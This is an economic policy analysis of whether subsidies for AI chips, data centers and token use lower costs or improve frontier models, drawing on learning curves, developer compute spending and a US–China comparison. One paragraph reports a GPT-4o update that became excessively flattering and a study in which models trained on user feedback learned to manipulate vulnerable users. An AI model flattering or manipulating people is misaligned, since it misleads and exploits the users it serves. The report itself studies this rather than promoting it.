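Production would also have to grow implausibly fast. In the second row of the table, the country is making 33 million accelerators a year by the time it catches up. With two logic chips in each accelerator, 60 chips on a wafer and a yield of 40 percent, that would take about 230,000 wafers a month, or about 115,000 at a yield of 80 percent. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027.

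Very fast growth might slow learning. Neuhoff (2008) argues in *Learning by Doing with Constrained Growth Rates* that companies learn by building one production line, seeing what went wrong and improving the next, so they learn less from lines built at the same time. In the studies Neuhoff surveyed, output rarely grew by more than 35 percent a year. But those studies showed no clear link between an industry's growth and its learning rate, and American war factories learned while expanding much faster than that.

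The example also assumes that the rival sells at cost. With a gross margin of 75 percent, the rival would charge $40,000 for an accelerator that costs $10,000 to make. The national chipmaker could then undercut it without a subsidy, even with a cost of $20,000. The IEA handbook, drawing on the Boston Consulting Group, calls this a "price umbrella", under which newcomers can gain experience while the leader keeps its prices high. This period often ends in a shakeout, when prices fall by around 40 percent per doubling of output. A newcomer that had looked competitive would then need support.

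If a government bars the rival's chips, domestic users bear the learning investment through higher prices or slower computing, and this burden would not appear in any subsidy budget.

### Whether one more purchase pays for itself

On the worldwide curve there is no rival to catch, and the return on a subsidy is the saving on everything that buyers purchase later. For a small S, an extra S of output lowers the cost by a fraction of roughly b · S/X. Adding up the savings while cumulative output grows from X₁ to X₂ gives

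total saving = b · S · ln(X₂/X₁)

A $50 billion subsidy saves buyers about $12 billion with each further doubling of cumulative output. At a trillion dollars of spending a year, the first doubling, from $1,150 billion to $2,300 billion, would take little more than a year. The second would require twice as much spending and save the same $12 billion. The savings would equal the original $50 billion only after four doublings, or some $17 trillion of further purchases.

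The extra chips would be useful in themselves, so the future savings would not have to cover their full price. Neuhoff did the same calculation for solar power in Europe, assuming a learning rate of 20 percent. Electricity from one more unit cost 250 euros per megawatt-hour. That electricity was worth 62.50 euros, and the extra unit lowered future costs by 153 euros, leaving a loss of 34.50 euros, though the programme as a whole could still be profitable.

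The result reversed when Neuhoff assumed that solar output could grow by at most 30 percent a year. One more unit this year then allowed 1.3 more next year and 1.69 more the year after. If the limit lasted 23 years, the extra unit was worth about 13,500 euros. This argument depends on extra purchases making the industry larger. AI chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill, so another order adds little to what they can make next year. Neuhoff's reasoning applies better to money for new chip, memory and packaging plants, if private companies would not have built them as quickly without it.

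### Purchases that would have happened anyway

A government usually cannot tell which purchases depend on its subsidy. The share of subsidized output that would not have been produced otherwise, called additionality, is often low in industries where customers are already eager to buy.

Suppose companies plan to spend $100 million on accelerators and a city refunds 30 percent of the price. If a 1 percent lower price raises purchases by 0.5 percent (a price elasticity of 0.5), they will buy about $120 million worth at the old price. The refund costs the city $36 million and brings about $20 million of extra purchases, or about 54 cents per public dollar. With an elasticity of 1, each public dollar would add a full dollar of purchases, and if companies ignored the price, it would add nothing. For AI use as a whole, Demirer and colleagues expected a short-run elasticity well below their marketplace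 estimate of 1.11.

At 54 cents of added output per public dollar, $50 billion of subsidies adds $27 billion of output. On the worldwide curve, that lowers cost by 0.8 percent, compared with 1.5 percent if output rose by the full $50 billion. In the closed national industry, it still lowers cost by 38 percent, compared with 47 percent, because the first few doublings of cumulative output require the least spending.

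Evidence from data centers suggests that subsidies lead to little AI investment that would not have happened anyway. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) presents a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center valued at roughly $10 billion over its life. In the model, losing typical state tax incentives would cost an American project $338 million, while a one-year delay would cost about $550 million. The paper concludes that subsidies must be very large to make much difference and that governments should not spend scarce public money on such a lucrative industry.

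The model compares places to build, so it gives little direct evidence of how much companies would build in total. But in the model, a year's delay costs companies more than the tax incentives save them. This suggests that a government could do more for AI output by approving power connections faster, at little cost to its budget.

### Shortages and margins

A subsidy adds to cumulative output only if manufacturers can make the extra units. Cloud companies' demand for AI capacity exceeded supply early in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Microsoft then planned to spend $190 billion over the year and attributed $25 billion of that, about 13 percent, to higher prices for memory chips and other components. That $25 billion bought no extra equipment. In October Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

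If output were completely fixed, a $50 billion subsidy would go entirely into higher prices, and S would be zero on both curves. Higher prices encourage suppliers to expand, as they did for makers of solar-panel silicon after 2006, but new factories take years to build. In the meantime, a subsidy in one country can raise costs for buyers in every other country.

When production gets cheaper, buyers benefit only if sellers lower their prices. Economists call the share of a saving that reaches buyers the pass-through. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), so production accounts for only about a quarter of its prices. If a subsidy lowered Nvidia's production cost by 1.5 percent and Nvidia passed on the whole saving, its prices would fall by 0.4 percent.

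Nvidia's margin was also about 75 percent in its 2025 fiscal year, so its prices and production costs seem to have changed by roughly the same proportion since then. This is weak evidence that Nvidia doesn't keep every new saving, since its margin would otherwise have risen, though higher memory costs could have offset such a rise. A government that spent $50 billion on extra Nvidia accelerators at this margin would pay about $13 billion for production and $37 billion for everything else, including research and profit.

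Some of that profit pays for the next generation of chips, which may improve performance more than production experience does. Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the same quarter.

### Solar's customers and AI's

Germany's tariff could account for about half of the world's new solar capacity in 2009 because few customers would pay full price. Wene (2017) argues in *Learning curves and government deployment programmes challenge conventional economic wisdom* that learning curves justify government deployment programmes for new technologies, particularly those far from breaking even, and puts such programmes on a par with research.

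It would be much harder for a single government to create half of the market for AI accelerators, as Germany nearly did for solar panels. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that companies and governments will put almost $1 trillion into data centers in 2026. To create half of the market, a government would have to prompt another $1 trillion of purchases, roughly what the United States spends on defense in a year. A 30 percent refund on those purchases would cost $300 billion, before counting refunds to companies that would have bought anyway. Nvidia's data-center business takes in $50 billion about every six weeks.

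Private demand could still weaken. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent more cash in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses generated. Over the previous 12 months, the four largest spenders' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was $62 billion, 70 percent less than a year earlier. If lenders and shareholders lost patience, more of what a government paid for would be additional to private purchases, and chipmakers would have spare capacity to fill the orders. But the output of the boom years would still count toward X, so an extra $50 billion would lower costs on the worldwide curve by only about 1.5 percent.

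## Whether subsidized deployment raises the best AI capability or spreads what exists

Even a subsidy that barely lowers the cost of AI could improve the best models if the extra use helped developers build them. Customers provide revenue that can pay for research and data that developers can learn from. Large orders may make chips cheaper, which would allow larger training runs. Developers who serve many customers may also find ways to run models more cheaply, which would lower the cost of the kinds of training that consist mostly of running the model. But serving customers uses chips that developers could otherwise use for experiments.

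### How developers divide their computing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to accounts it published that October for a planned public share sale. Most of the money went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

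| Developer | Period | Research and training | Serving customers | Share for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3 billion | under a third |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

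Suppose a developer cannot get more chips and a subsidy raises the use of its models by 20 percent. If it uses half of its chips for customers, that share will rise to 60 percent, and research will lose a fifth of its computing. If customers start with a third of the chips, research will lose a tenth.

At Anthropic, growth in use has not taken computing away from research so far. Its revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while the share of computing that went to customers fell. The comparison is rough because the 2025 figures rely partly on press reports. More efficient serving probably helped. The industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so each unit of computing could run about 1.8 times as many agents.

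Chips are still scarce. In April 2026 the industry was not buying enough computing to meet demand, despite record investment, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Developers also can't always move chips from customers to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company serves a developer's model on its own machines, the developer may have no right to use those machines for anything else.

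### Revenue that pays for research

In early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08 per dollar, counting the cost of training new models, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Its customers were therefore paying for all of its computing, including research.

Anthropic also appears to have spent much of its new revenue on more computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that its revenue rose 45 percent in the third quarter to $16.8 billion, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts that quarter's computing bill at nearly $10 billion. Together with Lorica's ratio, these figures imply that quarterly revenue rose by about $5 billion and quarterly computing costs by about $4 billion. We would expect this if deployment paid for research, although some of the extra computing must have gone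 to serving the extra customers.

Subsidizing users would be an inefficient way to produce the same effect. In the earlier example of a 30 percent refund on accelerators, a city paid $36 million for about $20 million of extra purchases. If the city refunded token bills instead and extra spending rose by the same amount, developers would keep about $15 million after the cost of serving the extra requests, at the median gross margin of 73 percent that Zhang and colleagues use. A research grant of $36 million would provide more than twice as much, unless the developer cut its own research budget in response. Cloud companies would also take some of the $15 million. According to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic does not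 disclose how much it pays them.

Extra revenue only speeds up research if a lack of money is slowing it down. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so an extra $15 million would not speed up its research. Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. Money could matter more later, since Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing.

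Some use also brings in little or no money for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI took in $6 billion between the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 and December, and spent $4 billion on inference, including for free users. Staff cost another $1 billion, leaving $1 billion for all other costs. A subsidy that brought in more free users would have left less.

Smaller developers are more likely to be short of money. Z.ai had revenue of $27 million in the first half of 2025, about a seventh of what it spent on research computing. Shanghai's budget for model vouchers, about $42 million, is tiny relative to the world market but larger than that revenue. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025. If the whole voucher budget became extra sales for MiniMax and its inference costs rose in proportion, about $12 million would remain after those costs. That would cover 8 percent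 of what MiniMax spent on research computing in those months, compared with 30 percent if it had received the $42 million as a grant.

### What developers learn from users

OpenAI says better models lead to better products, which bring in more usage and learning, which improve the models again. It does not say how large the effect is. Search engines offer better evidence because they have used their users' clicks to rank results for decades.

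In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied how much user data it received. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's. Almost all of Google's advantage came from rare searches, which the small engine had few earlier examples of. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) found little evidence that search results became less accurate after search engines shortened the time they kept users' records. User data therefore seems to be most valuable where a company has very little of it.

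The value of data from AI users probably also declines quickly as more is collected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on a few tens of thousands of prompts, many of them from customers, with help from people who wrote and ranked answers. This small amount of data brought a large improvement. Evaluators preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. China uses 500 trillion tokens a day, so another day's worth is unlikely to teach developers much about ordinary requests.

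Feedback can be more useful for a narrow product. The coding company Cursor reported in 2025 that it had trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28 percent more often. But feedback on autocomplete did not give Cursor a frontier model. The more advanced coding model it later released turned out to be an adaptation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as Graylin recounts in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

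Training on users' approval can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that these ratings had weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which models were trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally.

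Vouchers would also produce less training data than the increase in use suggests, because they go mostly to companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised not to train on business customers' data by default. Developers of open-weight models get no data when customers run the models on their own machines. A government that wanted better training data could pay experts to write and check difficult examples, including kinds that ordinary users don't provide.

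### Cheaper chips and larger training runs

A developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model if chips get cheaper. On the worldwide experience curve, a $50 billion subsidy lowers the cost of AI hardware by about 1.5 percent, so the same budget buys about that much more computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, which is equivalent to growing 1.5 percent every four days.

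A closed national industry has more to gain. If its chips cost 47 percent less, its developers could buy 1.9 times as many with the same money, which equals five and a half months of growth at OpenAI's pace. That could noticeably improve the country's best model. It would improve the world's best model only if the country's developers were already close to the frontier and its factories could make the extra chips.

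Most of the extra chips would also go to companies that don't train frontier models. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But a frontier developer can outbid other users and can rent computing from a competitor. SpaceX has built data centers for its own AI models and rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. A government that pays for a data center may therefore end up benefiting a foreign developer unless it restricts who can rent the machines.

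Putting chips into use sooner could matter more than lowering their price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States and 42 months in Germany. They argue that an early start compounds, because a developer with more computing can build better models, attract more customers and use its own models to speed up research. For a company whose computing quadruples every year, an 18-month head start is worth far more than a 1.5 percent discount.

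### Cheaper reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as math problems or software repairs many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Every attempt is inference, so a company that learns to answer customers more cheaply can also train more cheaply.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains how inference can be used to improve a model, with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero as the example. The model played 25,000 games against itself, running thousands of times before each move to look ahead. This search made it play better but much more slowly. DeepMind then trained a new model to predict the search results directly, and repeated the process with that model. Ord suggests that language models could improve similarly, by generating many solutions or essays and training the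 next model on the best of them.

If a share f of the cost of a training run goes to producing attempts, and better software makes them s times as cheap, the new cost as a fraction of the old one is

(1 − f) + f/s

Nvidia's engineers made the same chips run DeepSeek-R1 1.7 times as fast between September 2025 and April 2026. If attempts make up 80 percent of the cost of reinforcement learning, a speedup that large lowers the total cost to 67 percent of what it was, so the same budget pays for about 1.5 times as much reinforcement learning.

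The resulting gain in capability might be small. Using a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model, Ord calculated that 100 times as much reinforcement learning had raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 33 to about 66 percent. At that rate, 1.5 times as much would add about 3 points. Epoch AI considers this evidence thin because OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of the chart, and it cites a newer training method whose scores rose more than twice as fast as a standard method's. At that faster rate, the gain would be 6 points or more.

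A subsidy would lead to this gain only if developers learned something from serving extra customers they would not have learned anyway. Much of Nvidia's speedup may have come from research, and free serving software spreads such gains to everyone. Some of what companies learn from customers may also be of little use in training, because customers want an answer within seconds, while a training run can wait for a large batch of attempts to finish.

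Very large-scale deployment may also make it worthwhile to design special chips. OpenAI, which reached that scale without a voucher programme, reported that Jalapeño, its first chip designed for inference, processed more tokens per unit of electricity than the commercial systems it was compared with. Only a company with an enormous inference bill would pay to develop such a chip, but it can then also use the chip to generate attempts for training.

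### Why cheaper tokens don't make the best model cheaper

*The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the best models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching a given score has been falling 5- to 10-fold. If both trends continue, after a year the new best model will cost 15 to 180 times as much to run as a model that matches the old one. A voucher that refunds half the price cannot close that gap. It might persuade some customers to pay for the best model, but most would get far more for their money from a cheaper one.

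Part of the progress in benchmark scores comes from spending more on inference. *The Price of Progress* found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, improved about half as fast when it held the cost of running the test constant. Extra spending mattered much less on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times as much inference improves an answer about as much as five times as much training. By that rule, a customer who uses a 50 percent refund to double the computing spent on each question gets the same improvement as from a model with 1.6 times the training. Developers increased training computing about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024, so the improvement equals roughly three and a half months of progress. The refund gives more people access to frontier capability but doesn't raise it, because a richer customer could already have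 paid for the extra computing. Ord points out that access has become less equal, since OpenAI charged ten times as much for the version of its product that used the most inference.

### Short-lived models and research spending

Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks of the first month and falls by 96 percent in a year. Rivals' newer models take about four-fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models take between a tenth and a third, depending on the method. Price cuts on older models account for almost none of the loss. The decline is fastest in programming, where a model's share of tokens halves in nine weeks. In role-playing the share takes seven months to halve, and in translation it doesn't decline.

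These are shares of a fast-growing market. On OpenRouter, a typical frontier model that was still on sale after a year earned almost as much revenue as it had at the start. OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most, so models probably lose large business customers more slowly.

Their short life makes it hard for individual models to pay for themselves. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at a gross margin of 60 percent, a model has to be selling at an annual rate of about three times its development cost within roughly a month of launch, or about $3 billion a year for a $1 billion training run. Developers can still profit because much of what they learn goes into later models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead in capability shrinks by 40 to 50 percent a year, far more slowly than the value of any one model.

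Zhang and colleagues find that developers spend too little on such a race, even though much of what one gains another loses. Suppose an improvement to a model would bring its developer $100 million. Their main estimates imply that about $48 million of this is profit taken from rivals, which is no gain to society as a whole. But customers also receive about $65 million of benefits that they don't pay for. The improvement is therefore worth $117 million to society, 17 percent more than to the developer. If it costs $110 million, the developer won't make it, even though society would benefit.

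This supports a modest research subsidy. To get the developer to take on every project worth its cost, a government would have to pay about 15 percent of the cost of the most expensive ones ($17 million out of $117 million). It would waste money on projects the developer would have done anyway, and it usually cannot tell which those are.

The 17 percent could be too low or too high. It depends on a model of how companies set prices, and it leaves out both what other developers learn from published research, which would raise the value to society, and any harm from more capable AI, which would lower it. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, includes an option for research benefits that companies cannot capture, but users have to choose the size of those benefits. A national government has less reason to pay than the world as a whole, because many of the customers who benefit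 live abroad.

Even if developers invest too little, a token voucher is a poor remedy because it lowers the price of old and new models alike and rewards a developer for selling more rather than for improving its models.

### The United States and China as a test

If cheap, widespread use were enough to reach the frontier, we would expect to see signs of it in China. In early 2026, the latest Chinese models scored within a few percent of leading American ones at about a tenth of the price, according to Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. In April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese. According to Brookings, Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

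But China has not reached the frontier. Graylin estimates the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. In June 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were four months behind the frontier, or about 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index. That gap had grown slightly since October 2025, even though China's token use had increased several-fold. Benchmarks may also understate the gap, because models that learn by imitating others tend to do especially well on them.

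Low prices explain how Chinese models can lead in use without leading in capability. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances by about one standard deviation of capability a year, and that a model one standard deviation worse gets about a fifteenth as much use at the same price. A model four months behind would get about 40 percent as much use as a frontier model. Charging a tenth of the price would multiply its use by about five, if the price elasticity is 0.7. The cheaper model would then process almost twice as many tokens as the frontier model and earn about a fifth as much.

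The actual revenue gap is even wider. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Zhang and colleagues consider price elasticities of up to about 2 possible, and at that level the cheap model would earn more than the expensive one. The revenue figures fit the lower estimate better, although most AI revenue comes from outside OpenRouter. Chinese developers' models are widely used, but the developers don't earn enough from that use to match American research budgets.

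The price gap does not show that wide use has made Chinese models cheaper to run. If the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, a four-month lag would explain a price difference of about 1.7- to 2.2-fold. An American developer with a 73 percent margin charges 3.7 times its cost, so a Chinese developer selling at cost would widen the gap by another factor of 3.7. Together these would explain a Chinese price between a sixth and an eighth of the American one. More efficient models or sales below cost could explain the rest of the gap.

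The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of deployment, because the two countries differ in chips, research spending and access to each other's work. By Guo and Xu's figures, the United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China. Z.ai's research computing bill, projected to a full year, was about $370 million in 2025, an eleventh of Anthropic's. Anthropic's computing spending has been growing fourfold a year, so Z.ai was about 21 months behind in spending. Z.ai is one of China's smaller developers, and companies such as Alibaba can spend more, but the gap in capability is still much smaller than one would expect from the gap in spending.

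Chinese developers have made up much of the difference through more efficient designs. DeepSeek's V3.2 model, for example, reads long texts selectively instead of comparing every part with every other. Brookings reports that the model nearly matched GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, probably with far less computing. Alibaba and Moonshot have also cut the memory their models need by storing numbers with fewer digits. A chip shortage gave these companies a strong reason to economize, which is nearly the opposite of learning from abundant production.

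Imitation explains some of the rest. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using its models' answers on a large scale to train their own, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made similar complaints. Brookings considers this only a partial explanation, because the Chinese developers also publish genuine advances that American developers recognize. Graylin argues that these publications also help American companies, which can use Chinese methods without reconstructing them.

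Fast imitation makes it easier to spread AI capability but harder to profit from creating it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if open-weight models came closer to the frontier, the profit that developers take from each other would fall from 74 to 51 percent of the benefits that customers receive without paying for them. Developers would then have even less reason to invest as much as society would want. If either the United States or China paid for more frontier research, some of the benefit would reach the other within months.

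### What slows the spread of existing AI

Chinese cities that only want more companies to use AI do not need to reach the frontier. But a lower price may add less use than they expect. With a price elasticity of one, customers keep spending the same amount of their own money, so a 30 percent refund raises use by 43 percent. Use of OpenRouter has been growing 36-fold a year, a rate that adds 43 percent in about five weeks. Demand for AI as a whole probably has an elasticity below one, in which case the refund would add less than five weeks of growth at that rate.

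For many companies, tokens are a small part of the cost of using AI. Before switching to a new model, a company has to test it on its own work and adapt its software. Zhang and colleagues argue that the largest buyers recover this cost within weeks and that small ones may never recover it. Suppose a small company would spend $2,000 a year on tokens and $20,000 of staff time on changing how it works. A voucher for half its token bill would take 20 years to cover the $20,000. A subsidy for training, testing or software that many small companies could share would be more useful.

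Coding tools show how quickly AI can spread when switching is easy. A new frontier model typically becomes one of the ten most-used models in a coding application the same week it appears on OpenRouter. Elsewhere, rules and procedures can delay adoption for much longer. Graylin notes that the US military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for secret work, and cites reports that it used a 20-month-old model to plan operations in Iran. A discount would not have shortened the approval process.

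*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". But it also reports a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which companies had not gotten the value they expected from AI. Cheaper tokens reduce the loss on a project that doesn't work without fixing the project.

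### Which subsidies could reach the frontier

People who expect deployment to improve the best models can point to Anthropic, which went from losing money on computing to covering all its computing costs in little more than a year, and then bought much more computing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* that the developer with the most computing would win in the end. If that is right, anything that brings a developer more customers also helps it build better models.

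That argument is convincing for private demand, which has been large enough to pay for the research. It is much weaker for subsidies, because they add little to existing demand and partly replace money customers would have spent anyway. China has combined low prices with enormous use, but its best models still trail the leading ones by a few months. There is better evidence that subsidies for AI use spread existing capability, although they may not reach the companies that find it hardest to adopt AI.

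A token voucher could still improve frontier models if the developer were near the frontier, short of money, making a profit on each sale, and able to get chips for the extra customers without taking them from research. Anthropic and OpenAI have access to plenty of money, and many Chinese developers earn too little per token. An idle data center could supply the extra chips, but a developer would gain more from using them for its own experiments.

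Vouchers for renting accelerators are closer to a research subsidy when developers use them for training, as some in Beijing do. They could substantially increase a small developer's research computing, but unless the city also added capacity, the developer's extra experiments would displace someone else's. Publicly owned accelerators that researchers could use at low cost would have the same effect, and a government could require the researchers to publish their findings.

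Subsidies for chip and memory factories could have a larger effect on a country's best models where export controls have cut it off from foreign chips. The subsidies would have to fund capacity that private companies would not have built, in the part of the supply chain that limits the rest, which for China may be high-bandwidth memory. The developers that train the largest models would also need to get enough of the new chips, rather than officials spreading them thinly among provinces.

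Direct research grants are the most reliable way to raise capability. They work best for research that companies neglect because rivals would quickly copy the results, such as new training methods, and worst for a larger version of a model that a developer would have trained anyway. Governments that prefer to pay for use could promise to buy a specified capability that no model has yet, such as reliably checking the safety of a bridge design, and pay only once a model has it. This would increase the reward for developing new capabilities, whereas a voucher pays the same for a request to a two-year-old model as for one to the newest model.
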